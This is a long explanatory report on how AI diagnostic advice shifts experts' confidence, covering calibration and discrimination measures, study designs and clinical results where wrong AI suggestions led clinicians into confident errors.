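# How AI assistance shifts experts' confidence in their own judgments

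## What confidence in a judgment is and how it is tested

Confidence in a judgment is how likely a person thinks their own answer is to be right, expressed as a probability or a rating. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest X-ray and is 70% sure that the patient has pneumonia. An artificial intelligence (AI) system then shows her its own reading, which is also pneumonia, and she becomes 90% sure. Her accuracy on this patient is unchanged because her answer is the same, but her confidence has risen by 20 percentage points. Whether she had good reason to become surer depends on how often she is right in cases like this one. To measure that, researchers need many cases, each with a reference answer that they treat as correct based on a biopsy, an expert panel or some other standard.

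A rise in confidence matters because people act on how sure they are. A doctor in doubt may order another test or ask a colleague, but if advice makes her surer without making her right more often, she may skip those checks when she still needs them. The same problem arises when experts label data or check AI outputs, because whoever uses their judgments may decide which ones to recheck by how sure the experts were.

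### Confidence, trust and belief in one's ability

Researchers use the word "confidence" for several different things. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed images of eardrums and rated how sure they were, first without and then with advice from a made-up AI. These ratings express confidence in a specific answer, and comparing that answer with a reference answer can show whether the confidence was justified. In the survey *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, clinicians reported how confident they felt in identifying depression, and 77% chose "confident" or something stronger. Their replies express belief in their general ability rather than confidence in a judgment about a particular patient.

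Surveys taken after a tool comes into use have a similar weakness. In *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, 54 of 56 respondents agreed that a fracture-detection algorithm increased their confidence when it found a fracture, but only 32 felt more confident in ruling a fracture out when it found none. The respondents were summarizing their experience from memory, and their replies don't show whether the diagnoses they felt more confident about were correct.

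Trust in the AI is different from confidence in one's own judgment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these things, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its users in an uncertain situation. A doctor can trust a system and still be unsure about her patient. The literature nonetheless mixes the two. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* relies, in its section on physician confidence, on a strep throat experiment that measured perceived trust. One oncology study, *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, collected both ratings, and they were poor substitutes for each other. For liver cancer, trust in the AI and confidence in the AI-assisted decision correlated at 0.47. For lung cancer the correlation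 was 0.14, not distinguishable from zero, though it rose to 0.34 when the researchers left out two evaluators who had never changed a decision.

### An early warning

Psychologists knew long before AI advice existed that confidence doesn't always match accuracy. In Oskamp's *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (1965), 32 judges, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest students, read one man's case history in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about him and said how likely each answer was to be right. Every question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%. The judges' accuracy rose from 26% after the first instalment to 28% after the last, while their mean confidence rose from 33% to 53%. Their overconfidence, measured as the gap between confidence and accuracy, grew from about 7 points to 25.

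The result rests on only one case history, and the questions were clearly very hard. It is still relevant to AI advice, because advice adds to the material an expert has about a case, and feeling better informed can by itself raise confidence. The averages do not show whether the judges were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023), in *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, examined both properties by asking 898 medical students and doctors to judge claims about vaccine efficacy and *p* values and rate their confidence on a slider. They were overconfident overall, but their median confidence was 88 out of 100 on right answers and 67 on wrong ones, so low confidence was some indication of an error. On a harder task, working out how likely a patient with a positive test is to have the disease, 15% answered correctly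 and the median confidence was 80.

### The measures

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) distinguishes two properties of confidence. One is its overall level, which may be too high or too low. The other, which this report calls discrimination, is how well confidence separates a person's right answers from their wrong ones. The paper gives the example of someone who rates every right answer at 90% and every wrong answer at 80%, but gets only 60% right. Her average confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high, but it still separates her right answers from her wrong ones perfectly.

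Suppose an expert answers N cases. On case i she states a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1, and aᵢ is 1 if her answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not.

Accuracy is the share of right answers:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ aᵢ

Net confidence is mean confidence minus accuracy. A positive value means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence:

net confidence = (1/N) Σ cᵢ − accuracy

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of right answers at each level of confidence. A well-calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments is right on about 70% of them, a standard illustration that *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) also uses. An expert can have a net confidence of zero and still be badly calibrated, for example if she is 20 points too sure on half her cases and 20 points too unsure on the other half.

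The expected calibration error (ECE) catches this. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, took it over to measure people's confidence in their own predictions. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of cases nₘ in it:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

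Chance tends to inflate the expected calibration error (ECE) when there are few cases. An expert who reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time in the long run will often get eight or ten out of ten cases right, and the formula counts the gap between that result and 90% as error.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome. Lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − aᵢ)²

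Discrimination has its own measure, the area under the curve (AUC). The curve in question plots how often right answers and wrong answers clear each possible threshold of confidence, but the area has a simpler reading. Pair every right answer with every wrong answer. The AUC is the chance that the right one carries the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

AUC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ · tied pairs) / (right answers · wrong answers)

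A value of 1 means perfect sorting and 0.5 means none. A habit of giving high or low confidence ratings across the board does not affect the measure. *Measuring metacognitive performance* describes this as the measure's main advantage over a correlation between confidence and accuracy.

Some studies record only an expert's estimate of the probability of disease, b, so confidence has to be calculated from it. When there are two possible answers and the cut-off is 50%, confidence in the chosen answer is the larger of b and 1 − b. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) applied this conversion to data from 227 radiologists.

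### A worked example

Suppose an expert labels 100 cases without help. She states 90% confidence in 60 of her labels, and 51 of those are right. She states 60% confidence in the other 40, and 24 of those are right. Then she labels 100 cases with an AI's advice, states 90% confidence in every label, and gets 80 right.

| | Unaided | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 78% | 90% |
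| Net confidence | +3 points | +10 points |
| ECE | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Brier score | 0.174 | 0.170 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.50 |

Without the AI, she marks 60% of the cases at 90% confidence and is right on 85% of them, a gap of 5 points. The labels she marked 60% have no gap, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. To calculate the AUC, each of her 75 right answers is paired with each of her 25 wrong ones, which makes 1,875 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 816 pairs, and 843 are ties, which count as half. The AUC is therefore (816 + 421.5) / 1,875 = 0.66. With the AI, every pair is a tie, so the AUC drops to 0.50.

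Her accuracy has gone up and her Brier score has hardly moved, which might look like a small success. Splitting the Brier score into parts shows what happened. Fleming and Lau describe the split:

Brier score = outcome variance + miscalibration − resolution

Outcome variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it shrinks as accuracy climbs above one half. Miscalibration is calculated like the ECE, but with the gaps between confidence and accuracy squared. Resolution is how much her accuracy varies across her confidence levels, and higher is better. Outcome variance plus miscalibration minus resolution is 0.1875 + 0.0015 − 0.0150 = 0.174 when she works unaided and 0.1600 + 0.0100 − 0 = 0.170 with the AI. Her better accuracy with the AI slightly more than offset her worse calibration and complete loss of resolution, so the total barely changed.

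That loss makes errors harder to find. Suppose a second expert has time to recheck 40 labels and corrects every error she finds. In the unaided set, she rechecks the 40 labels marked 60% and finds 16 of the 25 errors, which leaves 9. In the AI-assisted set, no label stands out as more likely to be wrong, so she picks 40 at random and finds 8 of the 20 errors on average. That leaves 12, more than in the unaided set, even though the AI-assisted set started with fewer errors.

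*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures of how well confidence tracks correctness and found that many, including the AUC, depend strongly on how well people do the task. People's confidence generally separates their right answers from their wrong ones better on easy tasks than on hard ones. If AI advice raises accuracy, the AUC may therefore rise somewhat even if the expert is no better at recognizing her own errors. A fall in AUC alongside a rise in accuracy, as in the example, is harder to attribute to this effect.

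These measures are also less precise when each person judges fewer cases. Rahnev deliberately corrupted 2% of people's confidence ratings and checked how far each measure dropped. With 400 answers per person, the average drop was about as large as the measure's ordinary fluctuation, but with 50 answers it was about a third as large as the fluctuation. Clinicians in a study often read only a few dozen cases each, so an AUC for one clinician is a rough estimate.

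### Why a 5-point rating is not enough

Many studies ask for a rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 6 instead of a probability. Fleming and Lau point out that a rating of 4 means little outside its experiment, whereas anyone can compare a stated probability of 0.7 with the share of answers that were right. In the eardrum study, mean confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 6 when the AI's advice appeared, but these ratings can't show whether participants ended up overconfident, because there are several ways to convert them to probabilities. Dividing 4.2 by 6 gives 70%, treating 1 as 0% and 6 as 100% gives 64%, and treating 1 as a pure guess among three diagnoses gives 76%. A participant who was right on 70% of the images would therefore be well matched, underconfident or overconfident, depending on which conversion the analyst chose.

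Ratings can still show that confidence rose or fell, and researchers can use them to compute an AUC, which depends only on the order of the answers. Coarse scales are a problem even for an AUC, because people who use mostly 4s and 5s produce many ties.

The review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* accepts a single estimate for a whole series, such as "I got about 75% right", as a way to measure overall calibration. Subtracting the person's accuracy from the estimate gives their net confidence, but the estimate doesn't show which answers they doubted. To get both kinds of information, researchers have to collect a probability for every case.

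### Study designs

The radiologist at the start took part in the simplest design, in which the same person judges the same case before and after the advice. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design. In Ma and colleagues' version, participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw the AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. This design lets researchers trace every change to a particular person and case. They can also add stages, as in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Accuracy rose substantially with the AI's answer, to 49.8%, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Mean confidence was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 in the three stages. Comparing only the first and last stages would have shown that both measures rose, but not that accuracy rose after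 the AI's answer and confidence after the explanation.

The weakness of this design is that the judgment made with AI always comes second, and more time with a case can raise confidence even if the advice adds nothing. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US medical device regulator on testing software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, warns that extra time can also affect diagnostic performance. It adds that people reading the images may take less care the first time when they know help is coming, which makes the AI look more helpful than it is. The FDA's remedy is to choose some cases at random to get no AI reading, and to tell readers which ones only after they have recorded their first judgment. A study of confidence would also benefit from a comparison group that judges each case twice without AI, to show how much a second look alone changes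 confidence.

Randomly assigning experts to work either with or without the AI avoids the problem of order. Such a study can show how the AI affects average accuracy, calibration and discrimination when experts see its advice from the start, as many do at work. It cannot show how one person's confidence changed on a particular case, and it needs many participants because people differ considerably in how they use a confidence scale. In a variant, each expert works on some cases with the AI and on different cases without it. In the larger experiment that Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, each radiologist read 60 cases this way and saw none of them twice, so a radiologist's judgments with and without AI cannot be compared on the same case.

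To test how AI advice affects confidence, researchers have to assign the advice at random. In the first study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), confidence tracked accuracy less well among participants who had asked for the AI's advice. In the second study, exposure to advice did not weaken the link between confidence and accuracy. Someone who had only compared users with non-users might have attributed the difference to the advice, when it came with the decision to ask for it.

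In a crossover design, every expert reads every case twice, once with AI and once without, in separate sessions. Half the cases come with AI in the first session and the other half in the second, so that any effect of the session cancels out. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions to keep memory of the images from affecting the second reading. Researchers can then compare each expert's readings with and without AI, and she doesn't have to answer twice in one sitting. The design doubles the work and adds some noise, since a person's readings of the same image vary from month to month even without AI.

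A badly chosen set of cases undermines a study whatever its design. The FDA allows researchers to enrich a test set with diseased or difficult cases, but warns that readers who notice may change their behaviour. Case selection can also distort measures of confidence, because an expert who in her clinic is right 90% of the time when she is 90% confident will look overconfident on a set of unusually hard images. Errors in the reference answers have a similar effect, since an expert who correctly disagrees with a mistaken panel is counted as wrong and, if she was sure, as overconfident.

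### Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right

Averages over all cases can hide what happens when the AI is wrong, which matters most. Suppose the expert in the worked example got her 80 right answers by following the AI on every case. Her overall net confidence of +10 points would then combine two different results. When the AI was right, she was always right but only 90% confident, so her net confidence was −10 points. When it was wrong, she was always wrong but still 90% confident, so her net confidence was +90 points.

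Net confidence also depends on how many AI errors the researchers include. If the AI had been right on 95 cases and she had behaved the same way, her net confidence would have been −5 points, and a reader might have concluded that AI advice leaves experts slightly underconfident. In the strep throat experiment, the AI's recommendations were always correct, so the experiment could not show the effect of wrong advice.

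The split also helps relate confidence to behaviour. Ma and colleagues define over-reliance as following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance as rejecting its advice when it is right. High confidence is desirable when an expert rejects a wrong recommendation but harmful when the expert has just accepted it, and a single average cannot distinguish the two. Each part of the split also needs its own comparison with unaided judgments, because cases the AI gets wrong may be hard for people too, and experts may have been overconfident on them before they saw any advice.

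The practical obstacle is that good systems make few errors. An AI that is right on 90% of 60 cases leaves six AI-wrong cases per reader, far too few for a calibration curve. Researchers can deliberately include more of its errors, provided they report the two groups separately and do not present the plain average as a forecast for ordinary work. If p is the share of cases on which the AI is right in practice, the forecast is

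net confidence in practice = p · (net confidence on AI-right cases) + (1 − p) · (net confidence on AI-wrong cases)

and it holds only if the experts treat the advice in practice as they did in the study. People who have seen a system fail many times in one afternoon may well not.

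## What happens to clinicians' confidence when AI advice is added

Clinicians usually become a little more confident when they see an AI's advice. In the studies that recorded a rise, average confidence increased by roughly 4% to 12% of the rating scale's range. Accuracy varied far more, rising in some studies, hardly moving in others, and falling sharply on some sets of cases where the advice was wrong. Similar rises in confidence were therefore not always justified.

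### Confidence and accuracy both rose

The largest of these studies is *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, in which 259 Swedish doctors and medical students looked at 21 photographs of children's eardrums. Each photograph was shown on a large screen for 30 seconds, with the same short history of an 18-month-old boy with earache and a cold. Participants chose between a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum and an acute infection. They then went through the photographs again in a new order, this time with probability scores from a made-up AI. Two general practitioners and an ear, nose and throat specialist had agreed on the reference answers, using pressure tests and clinical data that the participants did not see.

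Accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, and mean confidence rose from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 6. The researchers made the advice right on 18 photographs and wrong on three, and the results differed greatly between the two sets.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Confidence without AI | Confidence with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 AI-right photographs | 67% | 83% | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 AI-wrong photographs | 41% | 25% | 3.2 | 3.2 |

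On the AI-right photographs, confidence rose by 6% of the scale's range while accuracy rose by 16 points, so the participants improved more than they realized. (The paper's count of individual decisions puts their accuracy with correct advice at 78%, not 83%, so the improvement may have been smaller than reported.)

Participants' accuracy fell by 16 points on the photographs where the AI was wrong, but their average confidence did not change. If they used the confidence scale the same way both times, their net confidence (confidence minus accuracy) rose by about 16 points. Working alone, they had diagnosed these photographs correctly 322 times. After seeing the wrong advice, they abandoned the correct diagnosis in 174 of those cases (54%).

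The clinicians were less confident about the three photographs the AI got wrong, both before and after seeing its advice, so lower confidence was still some warning of error. These photographs were also harder, which may have made the wrong advice more believable.

### Confidence held up where accuracy fell

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (Micocci, Borsci and colleagues, 2021) had already reported a similar pattern in a pilot study of skin lesions. Fifty general practitioners (GPs) judged ten lesions online, each from a photograph and a short patient history, and then judged them again after seeing the output of a fictitious AI. They rated their confidence on a five-point scale, and the researchers reported the ratings as percentages.

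| Lesions | Correct diagnoses | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five everyday lesions, AI right | 73.6% → 86.8% | 66.8% → 79.5% |
| Three uncertain lesions, AI right | 37.5% → 54% | 61.8% → 63.3% |
| Two lesions, AI wrong | 46% → 22% | 60% → 65.7% |

On the two lesions that the AI got wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points while mean confidence rose by 5.7 points. The researchers' test found no significant change in confidence, so the result does not establish that wrong advice made the GPs surer, but it does show that their confidence did not fall with their accuracy. One of the two lesions was a cancer that the AI called benign. The share of GPs who diagnosed it correctly fell from 60% to 34%, and the share who chose the right management plan fell from 76% to 46%, while their confidence went from 62.5% to 64%. The GPs knew they were in a simulation and might be more careful with real patients.

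The GPs accepted the AI's correct advice on the uncertain lesions, which they found hard. Their accuracy rose by 16.5 points, but their confidence barely changed.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested software that marks sentences in a child's medical notes that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and then suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians, about half still in training, each reviewed four real cases, two with the software and two without. For each case, they decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation and said how confident they were, which the researchers coded from 0 (not confident) to 2 (very confident).

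The clinicians were right in 57.1% of their decisions with the software and 66.7% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their mean confidence was 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it. The p-value for the difference in confidence is .058, just above the usual threshold of .05, although the difference is called significant in the paper's discussion. That p-value is also rough, because the test treated all 84 decisions as independent when each clinician had made four of them.

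The clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software's suggestion was right, with a mean confidence of 1.31, and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong, with a mean confidence of 1.40. The figures for wrong suggestions come from only ten decisions about two children. The researchers had accidentally left a sentence in one child's notes saying the child had autism. The software suggested that the child did not, and only two of the six clinicians who saw this suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the notes without the suggestion.

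Both studies are too small to show how much confidence changes when the advice is wrong. In both, however, clinicians who followed wrong advice were not, on average, noticeably less confident. A colleague using their confidence to decide which cases to recheck would have had little reason to choose these.

### Surer of the same answer

Clinicians can also become more confident without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often this happened among ten radiology residents with 3 to 12 months of breast imaging experience. The residents read 112 mammography examinations, one breast at a time, for 2,230 readings in total. For each breast, they chose a category from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion that guides follow-up and biopsy decisions, and rated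 their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later, they saw the same images with the AI's marks and its level of suspicion. They also saw their own earlier category and confidence rating, and could change either.

Mean confidence rose from 3.95 to 4.16. The residents changed the category in 216 readings (9.7%) and only their confidence in another 325 (14.6%). They had to choose a reason for each change from a short list. For 271 of the 325 confidence-only changes, they chose that they trusted the AI more than their initial judgment, and for only 18 that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. Trusting the AI more is an odd reason when the category stayed the same, but the replies suggest that the residents had rarely noticed anything new in the image. By subtraction, 200 of the 325 changes concerned breasts in which the AI had found nothing.

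The study's reference answer for each breast is the category that two experienced breast radiologists agreed on. The residents matched it exactly in 46.6% of readings without the AI and 47.6% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the AI, their agreement with the experts on which breasts belonged in category 4 or above, where doctors start to consider a biopsy, rose from 90.9% to 92.3%.

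The paper doesn't report confidence separately for readings that matched the experts' category and readings that didn't, so it is unclear whether the residents mainly became surer when they were right. But with the AI, they must have confidently disagreed with the experts in at least 33.7% of readings, because they gave a confidence of 4 or 5 in 81.3% and matched the experts' category in only 47.6%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 23.4% without the AI. Most of the residents' disagreements with the experts were by a single category.

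Researchers need a reference answer to tell whether a change in confidence alone is helpful or harmful. The experts' category can serve as one, but it is not a diagnosis. Without biopsy results or long-term follow-up, researchers cannot tell whether the residents became more confident about women who had cancer or about women who did not.

Radiologists reading lymphoma scans also became more confident, while the quality of their work stayed about the same. In *Comparative effectiveness of standard vs. AI-assisted PET/CT reading workflow* (Frood, Willaime and colleagues, 2024), nine radiologists reported on 15 scans, then did so again six weeks later with outlines meant to mark the diseased areas. The outlines were presented as AI output, but a radiologist had drawn them. They were correct on five scans, included healthy areas on five, and left out some of the disease on the other five.

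The readers' median confidence that they had identified the disease rose from 7 to 8 out of 10, with significant increases in all three sets of scans. Senior assessors, who did not know which reports came from AI-assisted readings, found no significant difference in quality. In 80 of the 88 readings with planted errors, the report's content was no worse than before. The readers trusted the AI less when its outlines missed disease, but they still became more confident in their own reports on those scans. Their median confidence that the AI had captured all the disease was 6 when disease was missing from the outlines, compared with 8 when the outlines were correct.

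### Confidence became a better or a worse guide to errors

A change in average confidence reveals little about how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest improvement in that separation. Eleven consultant radiologists looked at brain scans taken without contrast dye and predicted whether tumour would light up, or enhance, after the dye was injected. Each judged 100 cases alone and then judged them again within the same week with an AI model's prediction. The model's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without enhancement, was 82%, compared with 70% for the radiologists alone and 74% with its help.

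The clinicians' mean confidence rose from 6.88 to 7.23 out of 10 with the model. Their confidence rose from 7.09 to 7.61 for right answers but fell from 6.39 to 6.12 for wrong ones, widening the gap from 0.70 to 1.49 points. Each extra point of confidence corresponded to 5.1 percentage points of extra accuracy without the model and 10.5 with it, close to the 10 points that the researchers treat as ideal.

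Ruffle and colleagues also compared accuracy on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, using the top and bottom quarters of the confidence scores as cut-offs. The difference in accuracy grew from 0.155 to 0.333 with assistance. But this is an average over 12 "agents", one of which is the AI model, tested with and without the radiologists' help. On its own, the model was slightly more confident when it was wrong (10.00) than when it was right (9.81), so it had a lot of room to improve. The paper also reports the same mean and spread, 0.333 ± 0.116, for the correlation between confidence and accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error. The confidence ratings for right and wrong answers cover only the radiologists and are better evidence.

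The fall in confidence on wrong answers does not show that the radiologists became suspicious of wrong advice, because the researchers sorted answers by whether the radiologist was right, not by whether the AI was. Some of the wrong answers may have come from radiologists who rejected correct advice and felt less sure as a result. The wrong answers given with and without AI also differ, because the model's help removed some errors and may have introduced others.

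*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* provides a similar hint from endoscopic examinations for Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer. Incorrect AI indications led examiners to change their decisions wrongly at a rate of 16.4%. In those cases, the examiners were less confident and the AI's assessment was often unstable. Low confidence could therefore have helped identify some of the cases in which the AI had misled the examiner.

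In one dental study, AI advice made students' and general dentists' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, asked six dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists to look for early decay on X-rays of 369 tooth surfaces. They first worked alone, then, at least four weeks later, with an AI tool's marks. They graded the depth of any decay and rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Without the AI, all three groups were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. With it, they became more confident in both, and the gap shrank among the students and general dentists. The gap remained clearer among the dental radiologists.

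The quality of the two AI systems may explain part of the contrast. The brain tumour model was more accurate than the radiologists it advised. The dental tool found only 55% of the decayed surfaces, fewer than any of the three groups found without it, although it rarely marked a healthy one. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues suggest that the tool may have encouraged people to trust the surfaces it left unmarked. Seeing no mark could then raise their confidence whether the surface was healthy or decayed.

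### Experienced and inexperienced clinicians

Less experienced clinicians are generally easier to mislead. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which helped make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

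In both the lymphoma and autism studies, trainees handled errors less well than more experienced clinicians. On the questionnaires that Frood and colleagues gave readers after each scan, trainees failed to report the planted errors in 13 of 30 cases, compared with 3 of 28 for junior consultants and 3 of 30 for senior consultants. In Leroy and colleagues' study, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong after a wrong suggestion, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* likewise identifies young pathologists as the group most vulnerable to over-reliance. It recommends making confidence measurements part of the decision process, but adds that their effect on training would need a separate long-term study.

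Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by AI advice. The eardrum study's discussion section describes the most experienced doctors as not misled by wrong advice, but in its results their accuracy on the photographs the AI got wrong fell from 56% to 36%. The students' accuracy fell by about as much, from 35% to 17%. In the dental study, the radiologists became more confident with the AI but found fewer of the decayed surfaces, 70% instead of 78%. Their overall accuracy in grading decay did not change significantly, because they also raised fewer false alarms.

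All of these figures except the dental radiologists' rise in confidence measure accuracy, and there is much less evidence on how changes in confidence vary with experience. In the autism study, nearly all of the rise in confidence came from the trainees, whose mean went from 0.70 without the software to 1.15 with it, while the trained clinicians' mean went from 1.45 to 1.50. The difference between the two groups' rises was not statistically significant. The trainees were right in 13 of 20 decisions without the software and 11 of 20 with it, so better accuracy did not justify their added confidence. The eardrum study also divided confidence by experience, but two of its tables conflict. Students are among the more confident groups in one table and the least confident in the other.

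In *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that AI assistance is associated with higher diagnostic confidence, particularly among less experienced clinicians. They count this among the benefits to the diagnostic process. The autism trainees are a reason for caution, since beginners may become more confident when they have good reason to be unsure.

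Among specialists, AI advice may do more for those with the longest experience. The 11 radiologists in Ruffle and colleagues' study had 5 to 20 years of practice. Years of experience accounted for 51% of the variation in their mean confidence without the model and 76% with it. For accuracy, the share rose from a non-significant 16% to a significant 38%. The more experienced radiologists were both surer and more accurate with the model's help, although in such a small group a few individuals could have produced the pattern.

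### What the average hides

The overall averages in the skin lesion study are misleading. Across all ten lesions, the GPs' correct diagnoses rose by seven or eight percentage points and their confidence rose by about eight, but the two rose together only on the everyday lesions. On the uncertain lesions, accuracy rose but confidence hardly did. On the lesions the AI got wrong, accuracy fell by 24 points but confidence did not fall. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right on eight of the ten lesions.

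An average rise in confidence can also come from a minority of cases. In Cîrlig and colleagues' study, confidence stayed the same in 1,801 of the 2,230 readings, rose in 372 and fell in 57. The residents changed their category, their confidence or both in 76.7% of the readings they had first rated 1 for confidence, but in only 5.3% of those they had rated 5. Confidence could not rise above 5, which explains some of the difference. Still, the AI's advice had the most influence when residents were least confident, which is when they would otherwise be most likely to ask a senior colleague.

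Some of the rise in confidence may come from a second look at the case rather than from the AI, since clinicians in most of these studies always worked without the AI first.

| Study | Clinicians | Confidence without → with AI | Rise as share of scale range | AI always second? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* | 259 | 3.9 → 4.2 (scale 1–6) | 6% | Yes |
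| Micocci and colleagues | 50 | about 64% → 72% | 8% | Yes |
| Cîrlig and colleagues | 10 | 3.95 → 4.16 (scale 1–5) | 5% | Yes |
| Ruffle and colleagues | 11 | 6.88 → 7.23 (scale 1–10) | 4% | Yes |
| Frood and colleagues | 9 | median 7 → 8 (out of 10) | about 10% | Yes |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 | 1.09 → 1.33 (scale 0–2) | 12% (p = .058) | No |

In the studies where clinicians judged each case before seeing the AI's advice, no comparison group looked at the cases twice without AI, so the second look itself could have changed their confidence. Leroy and colleagues avoided this problem by having each clinician see each case only once, and their result just missed statistical significance.

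In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues had two radiologists, one with 2 years of neuroimaging experience and the other with 13, search 100 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The radiologists read a randomly chosen set of the scans with the AI and the rest without it, then switched the conditions about 40 days later. The AI did not significantly change either radiologist's confidence, and neither found significantly more aneurysms with it.

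That result is consistent with a second look causing much of the rise in confidence seen elsewhere, but a study of two radiologists is too small to establish this. They also had little reason to feel reassured by this AI, which found 74% of the aneurysms, while the less experienced radiologist found 78% unaided. They rated their confidence only in the aneurysms they thought they had found, so the study could not show whether the AI made them more confident that a scan was clear.

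Pooling results across studies would not resolve these problems. Ocker-Serger and colleagues decided against it because the studies in their review differed too much in design and in what they measured. People may also use the same rating scale differently, which would add to the difficulty. In the eardrum study, women rated their unaided confidence at 3.8 and men at 4.1, although their accuracy did not differ significantly.

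## How agreement and disagreement with the AI move confidence

An expert who sees an AI's answer next to their own has reason to become more confident if the two match and less confident if they differ. How much confidence should change depends on how accurate the expert and the AI are and on how often they make the same mistakes.

### How far confidence should move

Suppose an expert answers 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 700 right, while an AI gets 800 of them right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is right equally often on the questions she gets right and the ones she gets wrong. Both are then right on 560 questions (70% of 800) and both wrong on 60 (30% of 200). Because the questions have only two possible answers, they agree on these 620 and disagree on the other 380. When they agree, their answer is right 560 times out of 620, or 90.3% of the time. When they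 disagree, the expert is right 140 times out of 380, or 36.8% of the time.

If the expert can't tell which questions are harder, she should start with 70% confidence in every answer. Her confidence should rise to about 90% when the AI agrees with her and fall to about 37% when it disagrees. When it disagrees, the AI's answer is more likely to be right, so she should switch to it with 63% confidence.

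The expert's and the AI's errors are often not independent, because both usually work from the same material. A blurred image, for example, can mislead both. Suppose the expert still gets 700 questions right and the AI 800, but both are now right on 620 and both wrong on 120.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 560 | 620 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 120 |
| Only the expert right | 140 | 80 |
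| Only the AI right | 240 | 180 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 90.3% | 83.8% |
| Chance that the expert is right when they disagree | 36.8% | 30.8% |

The overlap between the expert's errors and the AI's makes agreement weaker evidence for her answer and disagreement stronger evidence against it. An expert who ignores this overlap will be 90.3% confident in the 740 answers on which she and the AI agree, but only 83.8% of them are right. They include 120 errors, rather than the 72 or so she would expect, and the AI's agreement has made her more confident in each one.

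The example also gives a way to check the confidence of experts who never change their answers. The expert's original answers are right 70% of the time overall, and seeing the AI's advice doesn't change that, so her gains in confidence when the AI agrees and her losses when it disagrees should average out to zero. If agreement raised her confidence to 90.3% but disagreement left it at 70%, her mean confidence in the overlapping case would be 85%, or 15 points too high.

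People and AI systems do share errors. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024), participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21. According to the online appendix, participants without the AI were right about 70% of the time on photographs the AI got right, but only 53% on those it got wrong. The AI was right on 76% of the judgments. These figures imply that when the average participant and the AI agreed, their answer would be right about 83% of the time, compared with 86% if their errors were independent.

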